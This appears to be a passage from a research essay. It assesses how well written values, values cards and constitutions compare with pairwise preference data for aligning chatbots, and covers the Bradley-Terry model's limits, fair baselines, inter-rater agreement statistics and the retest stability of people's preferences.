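In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show when this kind of failure happens. They prove that Bradley-Terry can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences could have come from drawing the winning and losing answers independently, each from its own distribution for that prompt. This condition may fail when the preferred answers are edited versions of the rejected ones, because the winner then depends on the loser. If it fails, training still settles on the closest set of preferences that Bradley-Terry can represent.

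They checked this with artificial data, where they knew the true preferences. When the formula was right, increasing the number of pairs from 128 to about 131,000 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. When the formula was wrong, the error fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6. In both cases the scores moved steadily towards the best that the formula allows. So if a reward model does badly and extra pairs barely help, the formula is a likely cause. Fitting a more flexible model to the same pairs would test this, because any improvement could only come from information the pairs already contained.

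The choice of pairs can also be the problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each version on general questions from UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74.0 percent for a safety dataset to 82.2 percent for UltraFeedback itself. The test labels came from another reward model, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about people's preferences. But the eight-point range between datasets is much larger than the differences between formats in most of these studies. Comparing written values with preference data therefore means little unless the pairs suit the test questions.

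### What a fair preference baseline needs

The value descriptions and the preference data should come from the same people, responding to the same prompts, for the same amount of time and money. Inferred values meet this condition easily because they come from existing choices. Values cards are harder to match because each requires an interview, and a person who spends 15 minutes being interviewed could have compared many answers instead. Even equal time may not mean equal effort. The comparison should also account for computing. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* sensibly produces half as many principles with ICAI+ as with ICAI, because each ICAI+ principle takes more computing to produce.

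Both sides of the comparison also need to use the same base model, and it should be a current one. When GPT-3.5-Turbo read the constitutions that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval labels, it predicted 39.5 percent of the choices correctly, while GPT-4o predicted 66.4 percent. Changing the model that read the constitutions therefore mattered more than most changes of format do. Most of the models in these studies are now old, and the results may not hold for newer ones. Stronger models might write better profiles, but they might also make better use of raw examples.

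The reward model needs as much care as the values method, with enough pairs, sensible training settings and some selection of the data. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training pair helped a model on separate validation pairs, and split 5,000 pairs into thirds by this estimate. Further training on the lowest third made two small models worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The highest third led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. A pair that helped one model could also harm another.

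Selecting preference pairs for each model improved the average win rate by 13.58 percent over training on the full dataset, using only 50 to 64 percent of the data. Someone who trains on a whole preference dataset with default settings may be comparing their new method with an unnecessarily weak baseline. ICAI+ filters and rewrites its principles, so the preference data should be prepared with equivalent care.

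Both papers on constitutions omit the easiest baseline to run, a language model that reads the raw choices in its prompt. ICAI's 65 training pairs would fit easily. If GPT-4o predicted new choices better from the pairs than from five principles based on them, then turning the pairs into principles would have lost useful information. If it did worse with the pairs, the principles would have helped by stating a pattern that the model couldn't find in the pairs alone. The paper by Sorensen and colleagues is the most informative of the three because it includes this test.

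Finally, the preference method has to allow for differences between people, as the OpinionQA results show. The decoder with no information about the rater is much like an ordinary reward model, which gives everyone the same scores. It got 52.0 percent right, so a researcher who used it as the only baseline would report that written profiles win by eight points. But the profiles lose by two points to a decoder that saw the same person's past ratings. The eight-point gap mostly measures the benefit of having information about the rater, which is not specific to written values.

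A developer could combine people's choices with demographics or written reasons. On OpinionQA, a profile together with demographics predicted as well as 32 past ratings did. But a test of whether the format of the values helps should add any extra information to both the written values and the choices.

### Choosing a yardstick

These studies mainly judge written values by how well they predict held-out choices or ratings. This is a natural way to measure how much information a record keeps when it is rewritten, but it favours preference data when used to decide which form guides a model better.

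Held-out choices come from the same people using the same interface as the training choices. If something other than people's values influenced the training choices, it probably influenced the test choices too, and a method that learns to imitate it gets a higher score. *Inverse Constitutional AI* reports examples of predictive principles that few people would want on a values card. On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a principle favouring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly all choices and correctly predicted 57 to 58 percent of those. On AlpacaEval and PRISM, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to fewer choices but correctly predicted over 70 percent of them.

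Suppose that out of 100 held-out choices, 80 reflect the raters' values, and in the other 20 the raters picked a longer answer that served those values less well. A perfect set of values cards would score 80. A reward model that got only 72 of the 80 right, but got 15 of the other 20 right because it had learned to favor longer answers, would score 87. The reward model would win the comparison, but a chatbot trained on it would reflect people's values less accurately and pad its answers.

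Profiles lost about a quarter of the information in past ratings. The lost information could therefore reflect habit and inattention, in which case losing it is harmless or even useful, or it could reflect real values that Gemini failed to notice. Sorensen and colleagues could find out by showing raters those of their own judgments that the profiles predicted incorrectly and asking whether they still stood by them.

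Scoring models by how well they follow cards or principles has the opposite bias, because the models given that text have already seen the scoring criteria. A result on either test is most convincing when it goes against the bias, for example if values cards predicted held-out choices better than a well-tuned reward model did, or if training on choices produced a model that followed people's cards better than training on the cards did.

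A fair test would have to be independent of both methods. Someone with no stake in either could write new questions, and people who had supplied neither cards nor choices could judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Quick choices between two answers wouldn't be enough, because they are more preference data, with the same bias toward long answers and lists. The answers would need to be similar in length and format, and people would need to judge them later, after using the advice. For example, parents could try a model's suggestions about homework and say a month later whether the advice had helped and whether they would want the same kind of answer again.

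That would be slow and expensive, and some questions have no outcome to check. For the girl considering an abortion, the best substitute is probably to give judges the arguments for each answer and time to think, then ask them again on another day. People's considered judgments have biases too, but neither approach would have used them for training.

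## Agreement between people on values and on preferred answers

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, and a reward model combines their choices into one score. If people agreed more often about which value applies, developers would have a clearer training target. Nobody appears to have measured both kinds of agreement with the same people and questions, so the evidence comes from separate studies with different labels, raters and statistics.

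### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label, and it depends heavily on how many labels there are. Two people who toss coins to choose between answers A and B will match half the time, while two people who draw at random from ten values cards will match a tenth of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

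Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agreed.

Take an invented example. Two raters compare pairs of answers, choose A and B equally often, and agree 73 percent of the time. Two other people assign one of ten cards to each conversation, use all ten equally often, and agree 55 percent of the time. The kappas are

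- answers: (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46
- cards: (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.50

Raw agreement is 18 points higher for the answers than for the cards, but kappa is slightly higher for the cards. That small difference wouldn't prove much, because kappa also depends on how evenly people use the labels. If two coders each give one popular card to 90 percent of conversations, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 85 percent raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

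Many studies report statistics related to kappa. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two raters. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a disagreement between the two ends counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one point.

### How often people prefer the same answer

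In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of judges agreed 56 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118, so agreement was only slightly better than chance.

People agree more about ordinary chatbot answers, though still not much. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been published only with combined labels. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Annotators diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that they preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who train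 on it get data that overstates how much Nvidia's annotators agreed.

Agreement can be higher on specialised tasks. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues using three labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 for the same judgments, so the choice of statistic can affect how high agreement appears.

The choice of raters also matters, and early RLHF teams handled it differently. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that Anthropic largely let crowd workers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, while OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Selecting labellers this way raises measured agreement, but high agreement within such a group is weak evidence of agreement among the public.

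### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed, and found that most of the disagreements came from differences in what annotators wanted, though a single disagreement could have several causes. Developers often treat such disagreement as random error.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
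| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Much of this disagreement has little to do with values in the sense that Klingefjord and colleagues use. In one pair, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Two annotators who care about the same things in a gift could still disagree about which answer is better. Other disagreements are plainly about values. In another pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer lists some while the other rejects the idea.

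Values cards would probably raise agreement, partly because they leave out length and format. That is an advantage if preferences about length and format distract from what people care about. But a developer still has to decide how long the answers should be, and the cards won't help with that.

Three of the researchers also labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 new pairs from each dataset, to measure their agreement with each other. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, well above the annotators' agreement about the answers. This is weak evidence that people agree more about reasons than about choices, because the three researchers had worked on the categories themselves and were describing other people's disagreements rather than stating their own preferences.

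### Agreement on labels for values

In *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), pairs of annotators with a background in linguistics independently judged whether passages of German text used moral values to support a demand. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.71.

| What people judged | Who judged it | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| The more persuasive of two arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | Study participants | 0.12 |
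| The better chatbot answer, MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Four annotators per pair | 0.27 |
| The better chatbot answer, HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Three to five annotators per pair | 0.39 |
| The better dementia-care dialogue (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | Three raters | 0.52 |
| Why annotators disagreed (Zhang and colleagues) | Three of the researchers | 0.58 to 0.59 |
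| Whether a passage moralises (Becker and colleagues) | Two annotators with linguistics training | 0.71 |

The labels for reasons and values show the highest agreement, but the people who gave them had more training and clearer instructions. The four preference figures also differ by up to 0.40, far more than the gap between the highest of them and the figure for reasons. Differences in the task and the raters could easily explain the whole ordering.

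The 0.71 figure also doesn't cover which values a passage invokes. For that step, one annotator chose among moral categories such as care, fairness and loyalty, and a second reviewed the choices, because having both label every passage independently would have taken too long. A reviewer is likely to accept a reasonable label even if they would have chosen a different one.

Annotators can agree independently and still be wrong. Three experts later rechecked the test-set passages that the first step had classed as neutral and decided that 278 of them did moralise, which is about one in six of the roughly 1,700 passages in the whole test set. If the original annotators each classed a fifth of passages as moralising, a kappa of 0.71 means they disagreed on only about one in eleven, so they must have agreed on some of the labels that the experts overturned.

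### Accepting a card and choosing the same card

The 95 percent acceptance of shared cards in the moral graph study is more like the reviewing step in the German study than like independent coding, because participants judged a card that GPT-4 had already picked, without seeing alternatives.

Acceptance can be very high even when independent coders would rarely agree. Suppose each participant would accept any of ten cards out of the 85. GPT-4 would reach 100 percent acceptance by finding one of those ten for each participant. Two coders who each picked at random from the same ten would match 10 percent of the time, for a kappa of about 0.09 if all 85 cards were equally common. Klingefjord and colleagues believe they can raise acceptance to 99 percent, for example by using approval ratings to improve the search for matching cards. That might satisfy more participants without making the cards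 easier to tell apart.

The existing evidence does not include a test in which two coders read the same transcripts, cut off before GPT-4 shows a card, and independently assign each transcript one of the 85 cards or "none of these". At three minutes per transcript, about 485 transcripts would take each coder 24 hours. The researchers should calculate chance agreement separately for each of the three questions, because otherwise coders would get credit for noticing that a conversation is about homework and not abortion.

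The coders would need training, because if crowd workers disagreed about the cards, the cause might well be the workers rather than the cards. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers and language models with human coders on text from 14 papers. Agreement with the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.199 for crowd workers and 0.329 for language models.

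Using two language models would cause the opposite problem. *TaP* (2025) reports that language models agreed with each other on more than 90 percent of preference labels, more often than people did. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

High agreement between trained coders would show that the cards describe people consistently, but not that people agree about what ChatGPT should do, which is closer to what preference labels measure. The moral graph study has some data on this, because participants selected the cards they thought it would be wise to apply to their question. Two people who saw the same card for the same question agreed if both selected it or both left it unselected. Since people selected about 38 percent of the cards, chance agreement would be around 53 percent (0.38² + 0.62²). The researchers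 report how often people selected cards, but not how often they agreed.

### What principles leave to the annotator

Buyl and colleagues call the freedom that principles leave to annotators "alignment discretion". They measure it with 21 principles, which researchers wrote as example statements for Collective Constitutional AI. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured, if either. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, in conflict if two favour different answers, and indifferent if none favours either.

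They applied this to two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. On those pairs, annotators tended to side with principles opposing conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and to side against those about helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle prevailed every time.

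When the principles agreed on an answer, annotators also went against them in 28.9 percent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles.

Both descriptions seem unfair to the annotators, who weren't working from these 21 principles. An annotator may have had a good reason that isn't on the list, and a single principle is enough to create a "consensus" if the other 20 don't favor either answer. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. In Anthropic's data, GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. So some of the 28.9 percent is probably disagreement with GPT-4o.

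The wording of the question also matters. PKU's annotators labelled which answer was better overall and, separately, which was safer. Buyl and colleagues used each set of labels to rank the principles by how often the labels favoured them when principles conflicted, and about 32 percent of pairs of principles changed order between the two rankings. Inferring people's values from their choices could therefore give quite different results depending on what the annotators thought they were choosing.

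A more promising idea in the paper is that narrower questions need less discretion. It should be easier to say which answer better avoids helping with illegal activity than which answer is better overall. If so, people should agree more when they judge answers against a stated value, which is much of what advocates of values cards hope for. But GPT-4o made all of these judgments, so the paper doesn't show that people would agree on them. The researchers also concede that even "reject cruelty" takes some interpretation.

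They also point out that adding principles reduces the number of pairs that no principle covers but creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific has the opposite effect. A moral graph is partly an attempt to avoid this trade-off, because its edges record which value takes priority in which context. Someone could test whether it works by giving annotators the cards with and without the edges and comparing how often they agree on an answer.

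### Rankings and criteria from the same people

The most suitable data so far is *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI's work on collective alignment. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The criteria are plain text, not structured values. Ranking the answers first may also have influenced how people rated the criteria.

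Researchers can't calculate agreement on the criteria that participants wrote, because only the person who wrote each one rated it. For the ready-made criteria, they could count how often two people both wanted or both opposed the same thing, and compare this with how often the same two people preferred the same answer. Both are close to two-way choices, so correcting for chance agreement would be fairly simple. Hitzig and colleagues plot how often raters agreed about answers in a follow-up study, but publish no matching figure for criteria.

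Some of the criteria they print conflict with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context.

In the follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 percent of pairs.

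The second figure is higher because averaging removes individual disagreement. If 70 percent of people prefer answer A, a method that always picks A matches the majority every time but only 70 percent of individuals. Two people chosen at random agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So criteria can predict people's choices more often than two people agree with each other, even if the criteria contain no information about how individuals differ.

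The same effect explains why, in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model agreed with the human majority 72 percent of the time while two people agreed with each other only 56 percent of the time. OpenAI reports that people agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that ranked answers using the company's Model Spec. That figure can't be compared with agreement between two people either, because it measures agreement between people and a model.

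### Vague agreement and real disagreement

Kappa corrects for some of the agreement that comes only from vagueness, because coders who assign a card to nearly everyone would be expected to agree often by chance. It doesn't detect cards that distinguish well between people but poorly between answers. For example, coders might easily tell which parents fit "Inspiring Discipline" without knowing whether those parents would want the boy to lose his computer for an evening or a month.

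The way criteria are selected can also produce agreement. The short version of CoVal keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and leaves out any that conflict with them. People would probably agree with most of the remaining criteria, because the researchers removed the ones people were likely to argue about.

Low agreement may reflect real differences in what people value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found wide variation in preferences among 15,000 people in five countries. In OpenAI's study, disagreements between people and the Model Spec ranking were concentrated in areas such as political and sexual content, where values would be expected to differ. If a format made these disagreements disappear, researchers would need to show that people's underlying values actually agreed. Whether a trained model should preserve such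 differences is a separate question about how to combine values.

Unlike careless raters, raters who really disagree about one refusal should tend to split the same way on similar refusals, and each should mostly make the same choice when asked again.

A better comparison would measure agreement on the same choice for both formats. One group of people would choose directly between two answers to a question. Each person in a second group would produce a values card for the same question, and a different judge for each card, who saw only that card, would choose between the same two answers. Researchers could then compare how often two choices within each group matched.

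Judges might fill the gaps in a vague card with their own views, so a third group would have to judge the answers without any card. If that group agreed just as often, the agreement could not be credited to the cards. Cards might even reduce agreement between judges. That would be a good result if the cards also made judges better at picking the answer that the card's author preferred, because the cards would then be conveying real differences between people.

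## Asking the same person again, and asking in other words

Two people who disagree about an answer may hold different values, or one of them may have no settled view and might choose differently next week. Asking the same person again helps tell these cases apart. Preference datasets seldom allow this, because a rater rarely sees the same pair of answers twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Some mismatches were not reversals, because participants could also say that the answers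 were about the same. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 percent, but even at 79 percent, people would have failed to repeat about a fifth of their preferences.

### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer retest on a moral question. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, shuffling which patient appeared on which side and the order of their characteristics so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

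The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents and has waited three years.

In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants made their own usual choice about 99 percent of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the hard ones. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six. (The paper's abstract puts instability on controversial pairs at 10 to 18 percent, but the averages it prints for individual pairs stop at about 14.)

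People seem to have changed their answers more because the choices were close than because they were careless. On the hard pair above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. A pop-up window asked them to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they would rate the two patients about equally.

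Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions predicted the same choice for about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients. But when the researchers simulated a participant who always applied the same rules, the models of that participant matched on only 89 percent of pairs, because 60 choices per session aren't enough to determine the rules exactly. So more than half of the apparent change between sessions came from the method.

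A follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, 6 to 20 percent of answers to a repeated pair went against the person's usual choice. These percentages understate how much people wavered, because a person's usual choice is the one they made at least half of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for a pair they saw six times would depart from their "usual" choice only about 34 percent of the time, so 20 percent is more than halfway to tossing a coin. The rates may also be higher among the public, since over 1,400 people started the study and those who kept coming back were probably more conscientious.

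### The ceiling that instability sets

Researchers often score a method by how many recorded choices it predicts, and unsteady choices limit how well any method can do. Suppose someone has a steady view on every question but gives the opposite answer with probability s, independently each time. Two answers to the same question match if neither is a slip or both are:

repeat rate = (1 − s)² + s²

If the person repeats 85 percent of their choices, s is about 0.08. A perfect account of the person's steady view would then match only about 92 percent of the recorded choices.

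That calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every question. If the person answers 70 percent of questions the same way every time and tosses a coin on the rest, the repeat rate is also 85 percent (0.70 + 0.30/2), but nobody can expect to predict more than 85 percent of the answers. So with a repeat rate of 85 percent, the ceiling on prediction is between 85 and 92 percent. In the kidney studies, people wavered mostly on the hard pairs, which suggests that real ceilings are below the top of the range.

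In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the reward model predicted 72.8 percent of the choices where people had called one answer much better. People repeated only 74 percent of those choices when asked again, so the best score a model could be expected to get is between about 74 and 85 percent. The model could be close to that limit, although comparing it with 100 percent makes it seem to miss over a quarter of what people want. The retest was too small to show how close it is.

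Boerstler and colleagues found that 86 percent of answers to the hard pairs matched the person's usual choice. That figure is already the ceiling, not a repeat rate. Judging by the averages and spread they report, two answers from the same person to the same hard pair would match only about 80 percent of the time.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats the 71.4 percent agreement between pairs of experts as a practical upper bound for its model, but a model could score higher. The majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair of reports matches about 86 percent of their individual labels.

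Instability also makes two methods look more alike than they are. Suppose values cards match someone's steady view on 90 percent of questions, a reward model matches it on 80 percent, and 20 percent of the recorded choices go against that view. The cards will then match 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the recorded choices, and the reward model 68 percent. Because the gap shrinks from ten points to six, a study that tested each method on separate choices would need more than four times as many choices to detect it.

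However, a high repeat rate doesn't show that a person's choices reflect their values. Someone who always picks the longer answer, whatever it says, will make the same choices every time.

### Single answers, averaged scores and values cards

Scores on psychological questionnaires can look far steadier than single choices, mainly because they average several answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) retested 200 people after two weeks, and its results show how much apparent steadiness depends on the statistic used.

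| What people repeated | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between chatbot answers (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Three days | Same answer favoured 68% of the time |
| Hard kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues) | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | Usual choice made 86–88% of the time |
| General Social Survey questions (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*) | Two weeks | Same answer 80% of the time |
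| Single items from a Big Five personality test (same source) | Two weeks | Same answer 58% of the time |
| Scores for whole Big Five traits (same source) | Two weeks | Correlation of 0.88 |

People gave a different answer to over 40 percent of the personality items, yet their trait scores hardly moved. Each trait score averages about nine items, so the errors largely cancel. If k questions all measure the same trait and their errors are independent, a retest correlation of r for one question becomes

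k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

for the average. Nine questions with a correlation of only 0.45 each would produce a score with a correlation of 0.88. A researcher who compared a values questionnaire with single preference choices would therefore be testing averaging as much as values. Averaging nine choices about similar answers would make preference data steadier too.

Established value questionnaires don't always come with retest figures. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* used the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks people how similar they are to someone described in statements such as "It is important to her to care for nature". It has 57 statements, three for each of 19 values. The paper gives reliabilities from 0.59 to 0.87, but these measure how consistently people answer related statements on one occasion, not whether they would answer the same way a month later.

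The moral graph study can't show whether values cards are stable either, because its participants were interviewed only once. In a retest, a card might stay the same because of the interviewer, GPT-4. It offered people existing cards that resembled their own, so a second interview might lead to the same popular card whatever the person's values were. Language models also answer more consistently than people. In the two-week retest study, simulated participants gave the same answer to 96 percent of the General Social Survey questions when the researchers ran the simulation again, compared with 80 percent for the real participants.

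A second interview should therefore use a different language model with no access to the first card. Judges who don't know whose cards they are reading could then decide whether the two cards express the same value. They should also compare cards from different people who discussed the same question. If cards match 60 percent of the time when they come from the same parent and 40 percent when they come from different parents, most of the apparent stability is not specific to the individual parent.

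### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether raters have preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

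Ghafouri and colleagues describe three kinds of invalid or weak response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it carries some information but may not carry over to another context. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale or not reading the answer. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and address the other two by improving how researchers ask.

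The researchers looked in PRISM for near-identical items that the same person had rated more than once. Scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20 percent. In 44 of these cases, the person had rated exactly the same answer from the same model. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled preference.

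The 57 percent figure applies only to the 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores conflicted. It therefore can't show how often people contradict themselves or give ratings with no preference behind them. The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, and relied heavily on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 cases of that kind as non-attitudes. But a rater might have scored the greeting against whatever other answers were on the screen.

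Ghafouri and colleagues' finding about the effects of inconsistency has a similar problem. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may just select severe raters. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

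They say the same problem affects the principles behind Constitutional AI, but they don't test this. The claim is plausible in a weak sense, because any list of 30 statements put to a public vote will include some that a given voter has never thought about, and the voter can click "agree" on those without having a view.

An interview gives people longer to form a view, but that view may not have existed before the interview. Most participants in the moral graph trial said it had clarified their thinking. This is equally consistent with the interview uncovering values they already held and with participants working out a position because someone asked.

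### Changing the words

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether people give similar harm scores to requests that differ only in wording. One pair of PluriHarms prompts asks for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average scores were 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and 24 percent of raters scored the two wordings more than 30 points apart. Another pair asks how to reverse-engineer an app for security research. The averages for this pair were 48 and 49, but 22 percent of raters still gave scores more than 30 points apart.

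The app result looks more like ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings than an effect of wording, because the changes in individual scores cancelled out. PluriHarms has no repeat ratings of the same wording, which would show how much scores vary even when the wording stays the same. In the reactor pair, the wording did shift the average, although one version asks to "maximize reactor power output", which may sound more like an engineering aim.

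The wording of principles matters too. When Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama-3-8B apply their principles to 1,800 conversations, its choices matched people's 57.8 percent of the time on average. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for positively worded principles as for negatively worded ones. They were 0.95 times as high for principles that describe a trait, such as being reliable, as for principles that describe a behaviour.

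The paper describes the first result as a 27 percent higher likelihood, but the figure is an increase in the odds, not the probability. If negatively worded principles match 55 percent of choices, their odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, which is a match rate of 61 percent. So positive wording raises the match rate by about six percentage points, and behaviour wording by about one.

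Even those six points may not come from the wording, because the researchers compared different principles rather than two wordings of the same one. Many of the negative principles concern narrow subjects, such as avoiding medical advice, that are irrelevant to most conversations. A cleaner test would write every principle both ways, as in the paper's own example of "most reliable" and "least unreliable". The result also concerns how a language model responds to principles, since nobody asked the people who made the original choices to choose again under a different wording.

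Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained a model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had another copy of Llama-3-8B compare its answers with its answers from before this training. The trained model won 63 percent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 percent on caution about medical advice, but only 26 percent on friendliness. Eight of the ten principles it followed best are worded negatively, and eight of the ten it followed worst are worded positively. Eight of the ten best-followed principles and five of the ten worst-followed use trait wording, which had matched people's choices slightly less often.

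Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained model won 45.5 percent of comparisons, so by this measure it followed the constitution slightly less well than before training. The training prompts came from a harmlessness dataset and probably made the model more cautious. That would improve its results on principles about avoiding things and worsen them on principles about friendliness, regardless of how the principles were worded.

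### Order, examples and the question itself

Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of patients and characteristics on every repeat, so their instability figures include any effect of order. Keeping the order fixed for half of the repeats would have separated order effects from other instability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. No rating moved by more than one point. This is encouraging, but the similarity of two answers doesn't depend on which comes first, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

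What people see first may also affect written values. Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI vote saw example statements, and CoVal's participants ranked answers before rating criteria. Showing randomly chosen groups different examples, or asking for criteria first, would show how large this effect is.

The kind of question asked may matter more than either. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic finding that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked for a number. Someone could do this consistently, in which case both answers are stable and the two questions measure different things. Similarly, the parent with the ten-year-old might prefer the answer that proposes fixed computer hours, say that curiosity is what matters here, and judge a value that balances the two to be wiser. Even if the parent gave the same three answers on a retest, that would not show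 which one a chatbot should follow.

Researchers could measure how the wording of the question affects people's choices by showing everyone the same two answers and randomly varying whether they are asked which one they prefer, which better serves what matters here, or which would be wiser. Without this step, a comparison of values cards with preference choices changes both the format and the question, so researchers can't separate their effects.

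### Telling a change of mind from wavering

Advocates of structured values expect people's views to change and regard some changes as learning. A participant who moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" after thinking it over would lower a retest score, but a moral graph is supposed to record that kind of move.

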